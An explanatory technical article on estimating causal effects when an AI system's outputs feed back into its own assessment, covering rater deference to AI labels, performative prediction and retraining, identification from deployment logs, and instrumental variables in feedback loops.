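# Estimating causal structure when an AI system's outputs feed back into its own assessment

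## What happens when an AI system influences the signal used to assess it?

Organisations assess AI systems from records of their performance. A hospital compares a risk predictor's warnings with what later happened to the patients, and a software company has people or other AI models grade a chatbot's answers. The AI system under assessment is the monitored system. An assessment signal is any measurement that people use to judge it, such as an outcome, a human label, a judge's score or a flag from a monitor (a person or program that reads a system's outputs or reasoning and flags behaviour of concern). The system often influences this signal, although most assessments assume that it does not. For example, a warning leads a doctor to treat the patient, or a rater reads the AI's answer before forming her own view. The signal then reflects both the system's characteristics and the effect of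 its outputs on the measurement.

A small example contains most of the problem. An AI system labels photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and human raters grade it by labelling the same photographs. The assessor takes the rate at which raters agree with the AI as the AI's accuracy. The raters, however, see the AI's label first. With probability *a* a rater simply adopts it. Otherwise she judges the photograph herself and, to keep things simple, always judges correctly. If the AI is right with probability *q*, the measured agreement *m* is

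*m* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*.

The first term comes from adopted labels, which automatically agree with the AI, and the second comes from independent judgements, which agree with it only where it is right.

Suppose the observed agreement, *m*, is 0.80. An AI with *q* = 0.80 would produce that figure if raters never deferred to it (*a* = 0). An AI with *q* = 0.60 would produce it if raters deferred half the time, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Even an AI that got every photograph wrong would produce it if raters adopted its label 80% of the time. The formula can be rewritten as 1 − *m* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*), which shows that the observed disagreement is the AI's error rate multiplied by the rate at which raters resist its label. Knowing only this product is not enough to determine the two factors. A million more ratings of the same kind would estimate *m* to within a tenth of a percentage point,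 but *q* could still be anywhere between 0 and 0.80.

Hiding the AI's label from a random subset of raters makes it possible to estimate both the AI's accuracy, *q*, and the rate at which raters adopt its label, *a*. Raters who cannot see the label cannot adopt it, so their agreement with the AI equals *q*. If they agree with it 60% of the time and the other raters agree with it 80% of the time, then *a* = (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.5. This still assumes that raters judge correctly on their own, which hiding the label does not ensure. If raters err on one photograph in ten, independently of the AI, those who cannot see the label would agree with an AI with *q* = 0.60 only 58% of the time.

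Real raters do defer: *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found this among crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions. Medical researchers know the problem from studies that compare a new test with a reference diagnosis. A positive result on the new test may lead whoever reads the reference scan to search it more carefully for disease, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls diagnostic review bias. The size of the bias is less certain. Catalog of Bias' *Review biases* cites an analysis in which studies without blinding overstated the diagnostic odds ratio (the odds of a positive test among the ill divided by the odds among the healthy) by about 30%, with a confidence interval from no overstatement to 90%. The effect probably depends on how much subjective judgment the diagnosis requires. In the extreme version, incorporation bias, the test result forms part of the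 reference diagnosis. This corresponds to *a* = 1 in the formula, where agreement is perfect whatever the value of *q*.

Some standards for medical AI already reflect this concern. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* (Oettl, Zsidai and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to state whether the people who assessed the outcome could see the model's output. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* treated annotators' access to the output as enough on its own for a rating of high risk of bias.

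### Causal graphs, confounding and identification

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. The graph for the raters has three arrows:

photograph → AI label
photograph → rater's verdict
AI label → rater's verdict

The assessor wants to compare the AI's label with a verdict that depends on the photograph alone, and the last arrow spoils the comparison. An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), sets a variable from outside. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) explains that this deletes every arrow entering *X*. Observing that *X* = *x* leaves those arrows in place, so whatever led *X* to take that value may also affect *Y*. The distribution of *Y* given do(*X* = *x*) therefore generally differs from the distribution of *Y* among cases where *X* happened to equal *x*.

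The usual reason for the difference is confounding, which arises when a common cause of two variables distorts the apparent relation between them. Suppose that raters may choose whether to open the AI's label, and that they open it only for hard photographs, which make up half of the total. The AI is right on 90% of the easy photographs and 30% of the hard ones, so *q* is 0.60 overall. With *a* = 0.5, raters who open the label agree with the AI 65% of the time, and raters who do not open it agree 90% of the time. Seeing the label raised agreement on the hard photographs from 30% to 65%, but comparing the two groups directly makes it look as though seeing the label lowers agreement, and as though the AI's unassisted accuracy were 90% instead of 60%. The comparison is confounded because difficulty affects both the choice to open the label and the rate of agreement. Hiding the label at random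 removes the arrow from difficulty to that choice, and so carries out the intervention do(label hidden).

An assessor who has recorded the difficulty of each photograph might instead compare raters within each level of difficulty. This requires overlap, meaning that similar cases received different treatment. The example has no overlap, because no rater judged a hard photograph without the label. Estimating the effects of an AI's outputs also requires overlap. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) points out that a predictive model is usually a fixed function of a case's features, so cases with identical features receive the same prediction. The data then offer no direct way to separate the effect of the features from the effect of the prediction, much as a regression cannot separate two perfectly correlated variables.

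These questions concern identification, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind, with stated assumptions, would determine a causal quantity uniquely. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call an effect identifiable if every function that satisfies the assumptions and matches the effect on the combinations present in the data also matches it on all other combinations. The three pairs of *a* and *q* above are rival explanations, since they fit the same agreement figure but differ on how raters would behave without the label.

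Estimation follows identification and means computing the identified quantity, with its error, from a finite sample. Once some raters work without the label, *q* is identified and a larger sample can make its estimate more precise. At 60% agreement, 100 such ratings give a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.70, and 10,000 give one of about 0.59 to 0.61.

In many cases the data can narrow a quantity to a range, but even unlimited data could not narrow it further. This is called partial identification. An agreement of 0.80 implies that the AI's accuracy, *q*, is at most 0.80, because the rate at which raters defer, *a*, cannot be negative. If earlier experiments suggest that raters defer at most half the time, *q* lies between 0.60 and 0.80. If the limit were a fifth, the lower end would rise to 0.75. The wider range is enough for an assessor who only needs to know whether the AI is right more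 often than not. These bounds depend on the model of the raters, however. If raters distrust the AI and overrule correct labels, agreement could fall below *q*, and *q* could then be higher than 0.80.

### Three routes of feedback

In assessment, feedback is a causal path from the system's outputs to its assessment signal, or from the assessment back to the system. Other fields use the word more narrowly. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) counts an effect on the outcome as a loop only if someone reuses that outcome, for instance to retrain the model. But a one-way effect of the outputs on the signal is enough to distort a score.

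Outputs can change the outcome itself:

case → output → action → outcome → assessment signal
case → outcome

Pagan and colleagues give the example of a lender who charges a higher interest rate to a borrower with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital models. A forecast of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, so the patient dies as predicted. A forecast of readmission may lead to follow-up care that prevents the readmission. The first model will tend to look more accurate than it would have if no one had acted on its forecast, and the second less accurate. The outcomes can be recorded correctly in both cases, so hiding the forecast from whoever records them would not remove the effect. The records still don't show what would have happened after a different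 output. Researchers study this problem under the name performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, observe that a model can achieve low error by learning from the data or by steering them.

Outputs can also change the judge or the measuring tools, while the truth stays as it was:

case → truth → judge's verdict → assessment signal
case → output → judge's verdict

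The skin-lesion raters are an example of this, and hiding the label works for them because it stops the output from influencing their verdict. A related problem arises when the output determines which cases get measured. A lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan, and police record crime only in the neighbourhoods they patrol. Blinding the judge doesn't help with cases that are never judged, so someone would have to measure a sample of them. It may be hard to tell from a score alone which of these has happened. If a predictor's accuracy rises after a hospital deploys it, the cause could be that doctors act on its forecasts, that their diagnoses follow the forecasts, or both, and each possibility calls for a different experiment.

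Finally, the assessment can change the system:

outputs → assessment signal → revised system → new outputs

Developers retrain a model on graded answers, choose between versions by their scores, or raise a threshold after too many false alarms. These changes can cause problems even when every score is accurate, because a figure pooled over several months may average over versions that behaved differently. The problems are more serious when the AI also influences the judge. If half of the raters' verdicts merely repeat the AI's labels, a model retrained on those verdicts learns partly from its predecessor's mistakes, which are now recorded as human judgments.

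### Loops and time

When outputs affect the signal and the signal affects the outputs, the causal graph contains a loop. Most methods for causal graphs require a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which has no loops, but the loop usually disappears once each variable is indexed by time. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with aspirin and headaches. Headaches lead people to take aspirin and aspirin relieves headaches, so a graph with a single node for each has arrows in both directions. If the variables are indexed by time, a headache in the morning leads to an aspirin at noon, which affects the headache in the afternoon, and no arrow points back in time. Since causes precede effects, two variables can form a loop only if at least one of them refers to several points in time.

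The same step works for a system that its developers retrain every week:

outputs in week 1 → score in week 1 → system in week 2 → outputs in week 2 → score in week 2

The dated graph has no loop, so the ordinary reasoning about confounding and overlap applies. It also shows a confounder that the loop concealed. Reisach and colleagues note that an outcome's past is a natural candidate for a confounder of its later values. Suppose developers retrain only after a week of low scores, and the scores were low partly because that week's raters were unusually strict. The score will probably recover when those raters leave, whether or not the retraining helped.

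The loop reappears when data are recorded less often than the system reacts. For example, raters might become more lenient within an hour of reading a chatbot's confident answers, and an automatic tuning process might adjust the answers within an hour of receiving the grades. If the developers keep only daily averages, each average covers many rounds of influence in both directions, and the dates no longer separate cause from effect. For this reason, *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (2016) distinguishes the system timescale, on which causes operate, from the measurement timescale, on which observations are recorded. Butler and colleagues warn that when the delay between cause and effect is shorter than one recorded step, the effect appears instantaneous, and methods that infer causal graphs may get the direction of causation wrong.

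Adding up data over time can make a one-way influence look like a feedback loop, a result that *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) attributes to Tiao and Wei (1976). Suppose that the quality of a system's outputs determines the grades exactly one hour later, and that the grades never affect the system. A day's total of grades then reflects that day's outputs, minus those from its final hour, plus those from the final hour of the day before. Comparing the day's total grades with its total output quality therefore shows how quality changed from one day's final hour to the next. If quality drifts slowly, this difference helps forecast tomorrow's outputs. An analyst with daily data will find that grades predict later outputs and may well conclude that the assessment is changing the system.

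The direct remedy is to keep more detailed records. For human raters, it may be enough to log when each rater saw the AI's label, when she gave her verdict, and which version of the system was running. Reisach and colleagues caution that separating a loop into dated steps can change the meaning of the model, and may be difficult for quantities that interact at high frequency, such as stock prices or gene expression. The same difficulty could arise when an AI judge scores outputs while an automated process continuously adjusts the system in response.

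## Can a deployed system's logs reveal the effect of its own predictions?

Economists studied this feedback long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not succeed, because an authoritative forecast would itself change economic activity. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a published forecast could change the outcome and still be correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short version of the answer. Let *p* be the forecast and *R*(*p*) the outcome that follows its publication, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The outcome cannot fall below a forecast of 0 or rise above a forecast of 1. If *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then *R*(*p*) must equal *p* for at least one forecast. That forecast comes true even though people react to it. Herbert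 Simon reached the same conclusion in 1954 about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the likely winner or the underdog.

If the response to a forecast jumps, there can be no correct forecast. Suppose 80% of drivers take the motorway if the forecast says at most half of them will, and only 20% take it if the forecast is any higher. Every forecast is then wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, makes the more practical objection that to calculate the correct forecast, the forecaster must know *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast, and each degree of belief leads to a different answer.

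The forecaster may not need to know *R*. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a learning algorithm can find calibrated forecasts by publishing forecasts and observing what follows. (Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time.) This works even if the response jumps as the forecast changes, because the algorithm can choose between forecasts at random. On the motorway, announcing 50% on half of the days and 51% on the other half would bring the average forecast and the average traffic both close to 50%, although anyone who compared the 50% days with the 51% days would notice the errors.

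A correct forecast is little evidence of how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, because it gives only one point on the curve *R*, and curves with very different slopes can pass through the same point.

### Retraining until the forecast looks correct

Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded the machine-learning study of performative prediction in 2020. Their framework uses a distribution map, which assigns to each model the distribution of data that would result from deploying it. For a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts), this distribution is written *D*(θ). Ordinary machine learning assumes that *D*(θ) is the same for every θ. In the framework's basic form, *D*(θ) does not depend on earlier deployments, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times.

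For example, a delivery company's system forecasts how many minutes an order will take, and couriers hurry less when the forecast is generous. With a forecast of *p* minutes, the average delivery takes 10 + 0.5*p* minutes. The developers do not know this rule. They retrain the system by setting each new forecast to the average delivery time observed under the previous one. Starting from a forecast of 0, they observe an average of 10 minutes. A forecast of 10 then leads to an average of 15, a forecast of 15 leads to 17.5, and the averages continue to approach 20. A forecast of 20 would produce an average of 20, so retraining at that point would change nothing.

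The framework describes such a model as performatively stable: it has the lowest error of all available models on the data that its own deployment produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model faces the data that it would itself produce. In symbols, where Risk is the average error:

stable: θ minimises Risk(θ′, *D*(θ)) over all θ′
optimal: θ minimises Risk(θ′, *D*(θ′)) over all θ′

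Developers can check stability from a log by fitting the best model to current data and seeing whether it beats the deployed one. They cannot check optimality this way because the log does not show what data another model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

Retraining does not always reach a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does under a condition on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The constant γ measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best value, and β limits how much the slope of the error changes when a data point moves. If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point, and each round multiplies the distance from that point by at most εβ/γ. In the delivery example with half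 the squared error as the loss, γ and β both equal 1 and ε equals 0.5, so the distance from 20 halves each time. If couriers instead reacted against the forecast so strongly that the average was 44 − 1.2*p*, a forecast of 20 would still be correct, but retraining from 15 would give 26, then 12.8, then 28.6, moving further from 20 each time.

The log at a forecast of 20 is compatible with very different effects:

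| Rule for the average delivery time | Average at a forecast of 20 | Average at a forecast of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5*p* | 20 | 15 |
| 20, with no feedback | 20 | 20 |
| 30 − 0.5*p* | 20 | 25 |

If the spread around the average is also the same, deliveries with a forecast of 20 can't distinguish these rules, no matter how many there are. Perdomo notes that, more generally, a predictor can influence outcomes so that they behave exactly as if they came from its own predicted probabilities. An observer may then conclude that it is simply a very good predictor.

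Two different deployments are enough to recover the slope in this example. Deliveries average 15 minutes when the forecast is 10 minutes and 17.5 minutes when it is 15, so the slope is (17.5 − 15)/(15 − 10) = 0.5. This calculation assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that nothing else affecting delivery times changed between the deployments. If a road closure added one minute to every delivery during the second deployment, the average would be 18.5 minutes and the apparent slope would be 0.7.

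Early deployments are also much more informative than later ones. Suppose individual delivery times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes and each round contains 10,000 deliveries. Comparing forecasts of 10 and 15 minutes gives a 95% interval for the slope of about 0.47 to 0.53. Four rounds later, the forecasts would be about 19.4 and 19.7 minutes, and the interval would widen to about 0.06 to 0.94. A company that keeps only its most recent logs may discard most of its evidence about feedback.

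The stable forecast is optimal for the deliveries, but in other cases it can be the worst one available. Imagine a crowdfunding site that publishes the probability *p* that a campaign will reach its target. Backers prefer likely winners, so the campaign succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Retraining leads to *p* = 0.5, where half of the campaigns succeed and the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Its average squared error is 0.25, which is higher than that of any other forecast. If the site always published *p* = 1, 90% of campaigns would succeed and the error would fall to 0.10. Perdomo proves that a predictor can be the worst available and explain none of the variation in outcomes, even if it passes every calibration test based on a bounded function of the features and the forecast. Good calibration in a log is therefore weak evidence about how a different predictor would perform.

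### Why varied predictions may not be enough

Most deployed systems give different predictions for different cases, so a single log might seem to contain the variation that the constant forecast lacked. The difficulty is that the cases differ too. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues analyse this problem for features that affect the outcome both directly and through the prediction. They want to know the average outcome for a case with given features under an intervention that sets its prediction:

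E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, do(prediction = *p*)]

Here *X* stands for the features and *Y* for the outcome. Anyone who knew this quantity for all *x* and *p* could evaluate a new predictor before deploying it by inserting its predictions. The ordinary relation between features and outcomes does not allow this, because it includes the effect of whichever predictor was running. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate the error that results from ignoring that effect. If each extra unit of prediction adds α to the outcome, and a model using only the features fits the old data perfectly, then under a new predictor the model's mean squared error rises by α² times the mean squared difference between the old and new predictions. With α = 0.5 and predictions that typically differ by 4 minutes, the increase is 0.25 × 16 = 4.

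Recording the predictions is necessary, but a deterministic predictor, which gives identical cases the same prediction, still leaves no overlap. Suppose that delivery time depends on distance, *x*, in kilometres:

delivery time = 2*x* + 0.5*p*

If the system forecasts *p* = 4*x*, the average delivery takes 2*x* + 2*x* = 4*x* minutes, so the forecast is correct at every distance. But the log fits equally well if distance alone determines the time, at 4 minutes per kilometre, or if couriers take as long as the forecast allows. A new forecast of 3*x* would separate these explanations, because the average delivery would take 3.5*x* minutes if both distance and the forecast matter, 4*x* if only distance matters, and 3*x* if only the forecast matters. The general proof works the same way for any deterministic predictor. Substituting the system's prediction for each *x* into the true effect gives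 a rival rule that depends on the features alone. This rule matches every record in the log but fails once a new predictor makes different predictions.

### Three sources of usable variation

The most direct way to measure the effect of predictions from a system's logs is to randomise them. If the system adds random noise to its forecasts, some orders over the same distance receive different forecasts, and the difference in their delivery times shows the forecasts' effect. The log can then support conclusions about any new predictor whose predictions the old system could also have produced for the same cases. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this condition output overlap. Noise of up to 2 minutes in either direction supports conclusions about forecasts within 2 minutes of the old ones, while noise with no upper limit covers every forecast in principle. Some systems already add such noise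 to protect privacy. In other settings randomisation has an obvious drawback. Randomising a credit prediction, for example, could mean charging borrowers random interest rates.

The randomness can also come from outside the predictor. If a prediction affects people only through a later decision, such as whether to offer a loan, randomness in that decision can be used instead. Measurement error in the predictor's inputs can help too. For example, if a university predicts students' performance from a test that measures ability imperfectly, students of equal ability receive different predictions by chance. Analysts can use this variation only if they know how the measurement error behaves.

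A deterministic predictor can also suffice if it is more complex than the process that produces the outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate this with a linear outcome and a quadratic predictor. In the delivery example, suppose that the forecast is 4*x* + 0.1*x*² instead of 4*x*. The average delivery time becomes

2*x* + 0.5(4*x* + 0.1*x*²) = 4*x* + 0.05*x*²

An analyst who assumes that distance itself has a linear effect can fit a rule of the form *ax* + *bp*. Only the forecast contains an *x*² term, so 0.1*b* must equal 0.05, which gives *b* = 0.5. Matching the *x* terms gives *a* + 4*b* = 4, so *a* = 2. With the purely linear forecast, there was no *x*² equation, so infinitely many pairs of *a* and *b* fitted.

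This argument depends heavily on assuming that the direct effect is linear. If long trips tire couriers, distance alone might produce a delivery time of 4*x* + 0.05*x*² without any feedback, and the log would look the same. The general result requires the direct effect of the features to belong to a known family of functions that cannot reproduce the predictor. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider this plausible because modern predictors often have far more parameters than the underlying relationship needs. But an analyst with only the log cannot confirm that the underlying relationship is simpler than the predictor.

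Discrete predictions can also help separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of distance. Suppose the company rounds its forecasts to 20 or 30 minutes, switching from one to the other at 6 kilometres. Trips of 5.9 and 6.1 kilometres are nearly identical, but their forecasts differ by 10 minutes. If average delivery time jumps by 5 minutes at the boundary, each extra minute of forecast adds half a minute to the delivery. This method, which economists call regression discontinuity design, assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the boundary. It also assumes that couriers see only the rounded forecast, since the jump would otherwise be harder to interpret.

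Researchers have applied the approach to at least one real system. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2023 study that used it to test an early warning system for high-school dropout across Wisconsin. If schools acted effectively on the warnings, a higher predicted risk should still help identify students likely to drop out, but the prediction itself should make them less likely to do so.

### The census experiments

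To test these results, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used features from about 200,000 California records in a 2018 Census Bureau survey. They simulated the predictions' effect on the outcome, so they knew the true effect. In the basic experiment, the outcome was a linear function of the features, plus α times the prediction, plus random noise. The training data came from a predictor fitted to actual incomes, and the test data came from one fitted to randomly shuffled incomes, so the two predictors' outputs were very different. The researchers then trained models to predict the outcome with and without the old system's prediction as an input, and repeated each experiment ten times.

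Adding the prediction as an input made the fitted model worse when the old predictor was linear and deterministic. The old predictor's output almost exactly matched the features' own contribution to the outcome, so the two effects were inseparable in the training data. The fitted model used only the prediction, estimating the outcome as (1 + α) times its value.

Including logged predictions as an input to a standard learning algorithm can make its estimates worse when their effect is not identifiable. Suppose each unit of the prediction adds α = 0.5 to the outcome, and a person's features contribute 50. The old system predicts 50, so the outcome is 50 + 25 = 75. If a new system predicts 30, the true average outcome is 50 + 15 = 65. A model that relies only on the prediction has learned to multiply it by 1.5, so it estimates 45, which is 20 too low. A model that uses only the features still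 estimates 75, which is 10 too high. In general, the features-only model's error is α times the gap between the two systems' predictions, while the other model's error is the whole gap.

The failure disappeared when the researchers added random noise to the old predictions, gave the old predictor quadratic terms, or rounded its predictions to four values. In all three cases, the model that included the prediction performed about as well on the new system's data as a model trained on those data. The model that used only the features became less accurate as α increased. Even small amounts of noise helped in further experiments. When a neural network with three hidden units determined the features' direct effect, including the prediction became useful once the deployed predictor had more than three hidden units.

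Even when the effect of predictions was identifiable, estimates of it from finite data still contained errors. With 5,000 training records, these errors grew and became more variable as the new predictions differed more from the old ones. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a predictor gradually and avoiding conclusions about predictors very different from the current one.

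These experiments show that standard learning methods can recover the effect when the assumptions hold. The experiments provide little evidence about how often the assumptions hold in practice, because the researchers built them into the simulated outcomes.

### When the assumptions fail

The results for complex and discrete predictors require separable effects, meaning that a given prediction adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the features are. Couriers might ignore the forecast on short trips but slow down considerably on long ones when it allows them to. The jump at 6 kilometres would then reveal the effect only for trips of about that length. Randomised predictions avoid this problem because the analyst can compare different forecasts at each distance.

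All the results assume that predictions leave the features unchanged. Customers might respond to long forecasts by ordering from closer restaurants, which would change the mix of distances. An analyst could still estimate the effect at a given distance, but would need to know the new mix to predict the overall average. Strategic behaviour is harder to handle. Fybish and Susnjak describe patients who exaggerate their symptoms at discharge because they know that a high-risk prediction brings follow-up care. The recorded symptoms then no longer correspond to the same underlying condition as before.

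Another assumption is that changing the model's prediction for one person does not affect anyone else's outcome, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a kind of locality. The paper's example of car navigation does not easily satisfy this assumption, since a driver's travel time depends on where the system sends other drivers.

Spillovers can make two sound methods give different answers. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a model in which a person's outcome depends on her own prediction and on the average prediction among her neighbours. If these have effects of 0.5 and 0.3 per unit, changing only her prediction by one unit changes her outcome by 0.5, but changing everyone's changes it by 0.8. When neighbours are so similar that they always receive the same prediction, a log from a full deployment can yield the combined effect of 0.8, provided the other conditions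 for identification hold. An experiment that varied one person's prediction at a time would yield 0.5, which would understate the effect of replacing the whole system.

The log must also contain the predictions, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues noted in 2022 were rarely included in benchmark datasets. A useful log would preserve every input the predictor used, with its value at the time, and the prediction people actually saw. Such a log has an advantage over records of human decisions, because a dispatcher may base an estimate on unrecorded factors, such as the weather, that may also affect the delivery. A predictor uses only its inputs, so no unrecorded factor can influence both its prediction and the outcome except through those inputs. The advantage disappears if a dispatcher adjusts the forecast before couriers see it, or if the company later overwrites the original inputs.

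### Uncertainty after repeated retraining

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a central limit theorem for estimates from a system that keeps changing its own data. The theorem describes the approximate distribution of the estimates' errors, which allows analysts to construct confidence intervals. The paper also shows how to combine a small set of labelled cases with a much larger set of machine predictions.

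In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) extended this work to retraining by gradual adjustments and to language-model systems. They divide the error after each round into two parts: the sampling error from the latest data, and the effect of earlier errors on those data. In the delivery example, a forecast that is one minute too high by chance raises the next average by half a minute. If every round has the same sample size, the variance of the forecast's error eventually reaches 1/(1 − 0.5²), or 1.33 times the variance calculated from a single round alone. A nominal 95% interval based on that single-round variance would then contain the true stable forecast about 91% of the time. With a slope of 0.9, the variance would be 5.3 times as large and the coverage only about 61%.

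To correct the interval, we need to estimate how strongly the data respond to the deployed model. As the delivery example showed, a log from a single stable forecast does not contain this information. Gao and colleagues obtain it by perturbing the deployed policy and estimating how the data change. Their method needs some deliberate variation and assumptions about the form of the response, but not a complete model of the distribution map.

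The tests used a synthetic population, simulated outcomes based on an educational study, and a language-model router, which directs requests among models. The router's choices determined which responses the system sampled, and therefore what it learned from next. Conventional confidence intervals covered the best model for the current data about as often as they should, but covered the stable point, the intended target, much less often.

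The people in the log may also respond to predictions differently from the people the system is later used on. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose predictions affect both its existing users and the wider population of potential users. In the worst case for learning, existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the app's records look better as its performance in the population gets worse. The paper derives limits on this discrepancy and finds a trade-off: the more the predictions change the world, the less can be learned from the resulting data. It also finds that retraining on data already distorted by predictions can tighten those limits.

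All of these methods begin with a model that already influences its data. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) instead proposes a test during data collection, before anyone trains or deploys the model. Researchers assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes.

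## Why does feedback mislead ordinary estimation, and what repairs it?

In the delivery example, a forecast could affect the delivery time, but the time of a particular delivery could not affect its own forecast. In a market, influence runs both ways at once. The price of coffee affects how much people buy and how much farmers sell, and the amounts they want to buy and sell determine the price. Economists call a model of this kind a system of simultaneous equations. Suppose that, in suitable units,

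demand: *q* = 120 − 2*p* + *d*
supply: *q* = *p* + *s*

Here *p* is the price and *q* the quantity. The terms *d* and *s* are independent shifts in demand and supply, caused for example by fashion and by the weather, and both average zero. The market settles where both equations hold:

*p* = 40 + (*d* − *s*)/3
*q* = 40 + (*d* + 2*s*)/3

An economist who regresses quantity on price hopes to find the slope of demand, −2, or the slope of supply, 1. The regression instead gives (Var(*d*) − 2Var(*s*))/(Var(*d*) + Var(*s*)), an average of the two slopes with weights that depend on how much each curve moves. If *d* and *s* vary equally, the result is −0.5. If the variance of *d* is twice that of *s*, the result is 0, and price appears unrelated to quantity.

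A variable that shifts only one curve solves the problem. If frost lowers *s* by 6, the price rises by 2 and the quantity falls by 4. The ratio, −4/2 = −2, is the slope of demand, because the demand curve stayed still while the market moved along it. Similarly, a fashion that raises *d* by 3 raises both price and quantity by 1, which gives the slope of supply. Economists call such a variable an instrument. The frost gives the slope of demand only if it doesn't shift demand itself and is unrelated to everything else that does. If cold weather also made people want more hot coffee, raising *d* by 3, the price would rise by 3, the quantity would fall by 3, and the ratio would be −1.

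Philip Wright published this method in 1928, in an appendix to a book about tariffs on animal and vegetable oils. Trygve Haavelmo explained the general problem in 1943. When several equations hold jointly, the random term in one equation usually affects the variables on its own right-hand side, so fitting each equation separately by least squares gives biased estimates.

### A worked feedback loop

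Control engineers face the same problem in closed-loop identification, where they try to learn how a machine responds to its inputs while a controller is adjusting those inputs. Switching the controller off would make this easier, but Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) point out in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* that safety or production requirements often rule this out, and that feedback may be inherent in economic and biological systems.

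Take a heated room with a thermostat. Let *y* be the temperature relative to its target, *u* the heating relative to its usual level, and *v* the effect of the weather:

*y* = *bu* + *v*
*u* = −*Ky* + *r*

The engineer wants to know *b*, the effect of heating on temperature. *K* is the strength of the thermostat's reaction, and *r* is external excitation: variation that someone adds to the heating independently of everything else in the loop. With *b* = 1 and *K* = 2, solving the two equations together gives

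*y* = (*br* + *v*)/(1 + *bK*) = (*r* + *v*)/3
*u* = (*r* − *Kv*)/(1 + *bK*) = (*r* − 2*v*)/3

If nobody adds any variation, *r* = 0, so *y* = *v*/3 and *u* = −2*v*/3. Every observation lies on the line *y* = −0.5*u*. The regression slope is −1/*K* whatever the value of *b*, and heating appears to cool the room because cold weather lowers the temperature and raises the heating at the same time. Gustavsson and colleagues explain that the analyst has recovered the inverse of the feedback rule instead of the effect of the input. Developers who tighten a chatbot's filter whenever complaints rise could make the same mistake, because strict filtering would coincide with many complaints.

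When *r* varies, the regression slope is the covariance of *u* and *y* divided by the variance of *u*:

(*b*Var(*r*) − *K*Var(*v*)) / (Var(*r*) + *K*²Var(*v*))

If the weather term and *r* both have variance 1, the slope is (1 − 2)/(1 + 4) = −0.2, which still has the wrong sign. If the variance of *r* rises to 100, the slope is (100 − 2)/(100 + 4), or about 0.94. As in the coffee market, the regression averages two relationships, *b* and −1/*K*. Stronger excitation gives more weight to *b* but never removes −1/*K* from the average.

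Using *r* as an instrument removes the bias. The covariance of *r* with *y* is *b*Var(*r*)/(1 + *bK*), and its covariance with *u* is Var(*r*)/(1 + *bK*). The weather doesn't affect either covariance because *r* is independent of it. Dividing the first by the second gives exactly *b* = 1, whether *r* has variance 1 or 100. This result depends on knowing the causal arrows in the loop, including that *r* affects the temperature only through the heating.

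### Direct, indirect and joint methods

The direct approach uses only the recorded input and output, as if there were no feedback. The regression above is its simplest form. It fails there because temperature and heating respond to the weather at the same moment. A delay can rescue it. Suppose that heating takes an hour to act and the thermostat is gentler, with *K* = 0.5:

*y*(*t*) = *u*(*t* − 1) + *v*(*t*)
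*u*(*t*) = −0.5*y*(*t*)

If the weather's effect is unpredictable from one hour to the next, last hour's heating is unrelated to this hour's weather. Regressing the temperature on last hour's heating then gives the correct answer, 1, without any external excitation.

But weather usually persists. If half of its effect carries over to the next hour, so that *v*(*t*) = 0.5*v*(*t* − 1) plus a new shock, the same regression gives 0. The heating was high because the room was cold, and an hour later the weather is still cold, which exactly offsets the effect of the heating. If the analyst includes the persistence in the model, only two values of *b* fit the log: the true one, and −1 with weather that tends to reverse each hour. Even a little external excitation is enough to decide between them.

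The direct method therefore depends on a correct model of the noise, meaning all the unrecorded influences on the output. Enqvist's Linköping University lecture *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* illustrates this with 10,000 samples from a controlled system. A model with the right structure for the system but an oversimplified noise term gave a biased estimate. Adding the correct noise structure made the estimate accurate. An engineer who does not know the noise structure can fit a very flexible model, which was also fairly accurate in this example.

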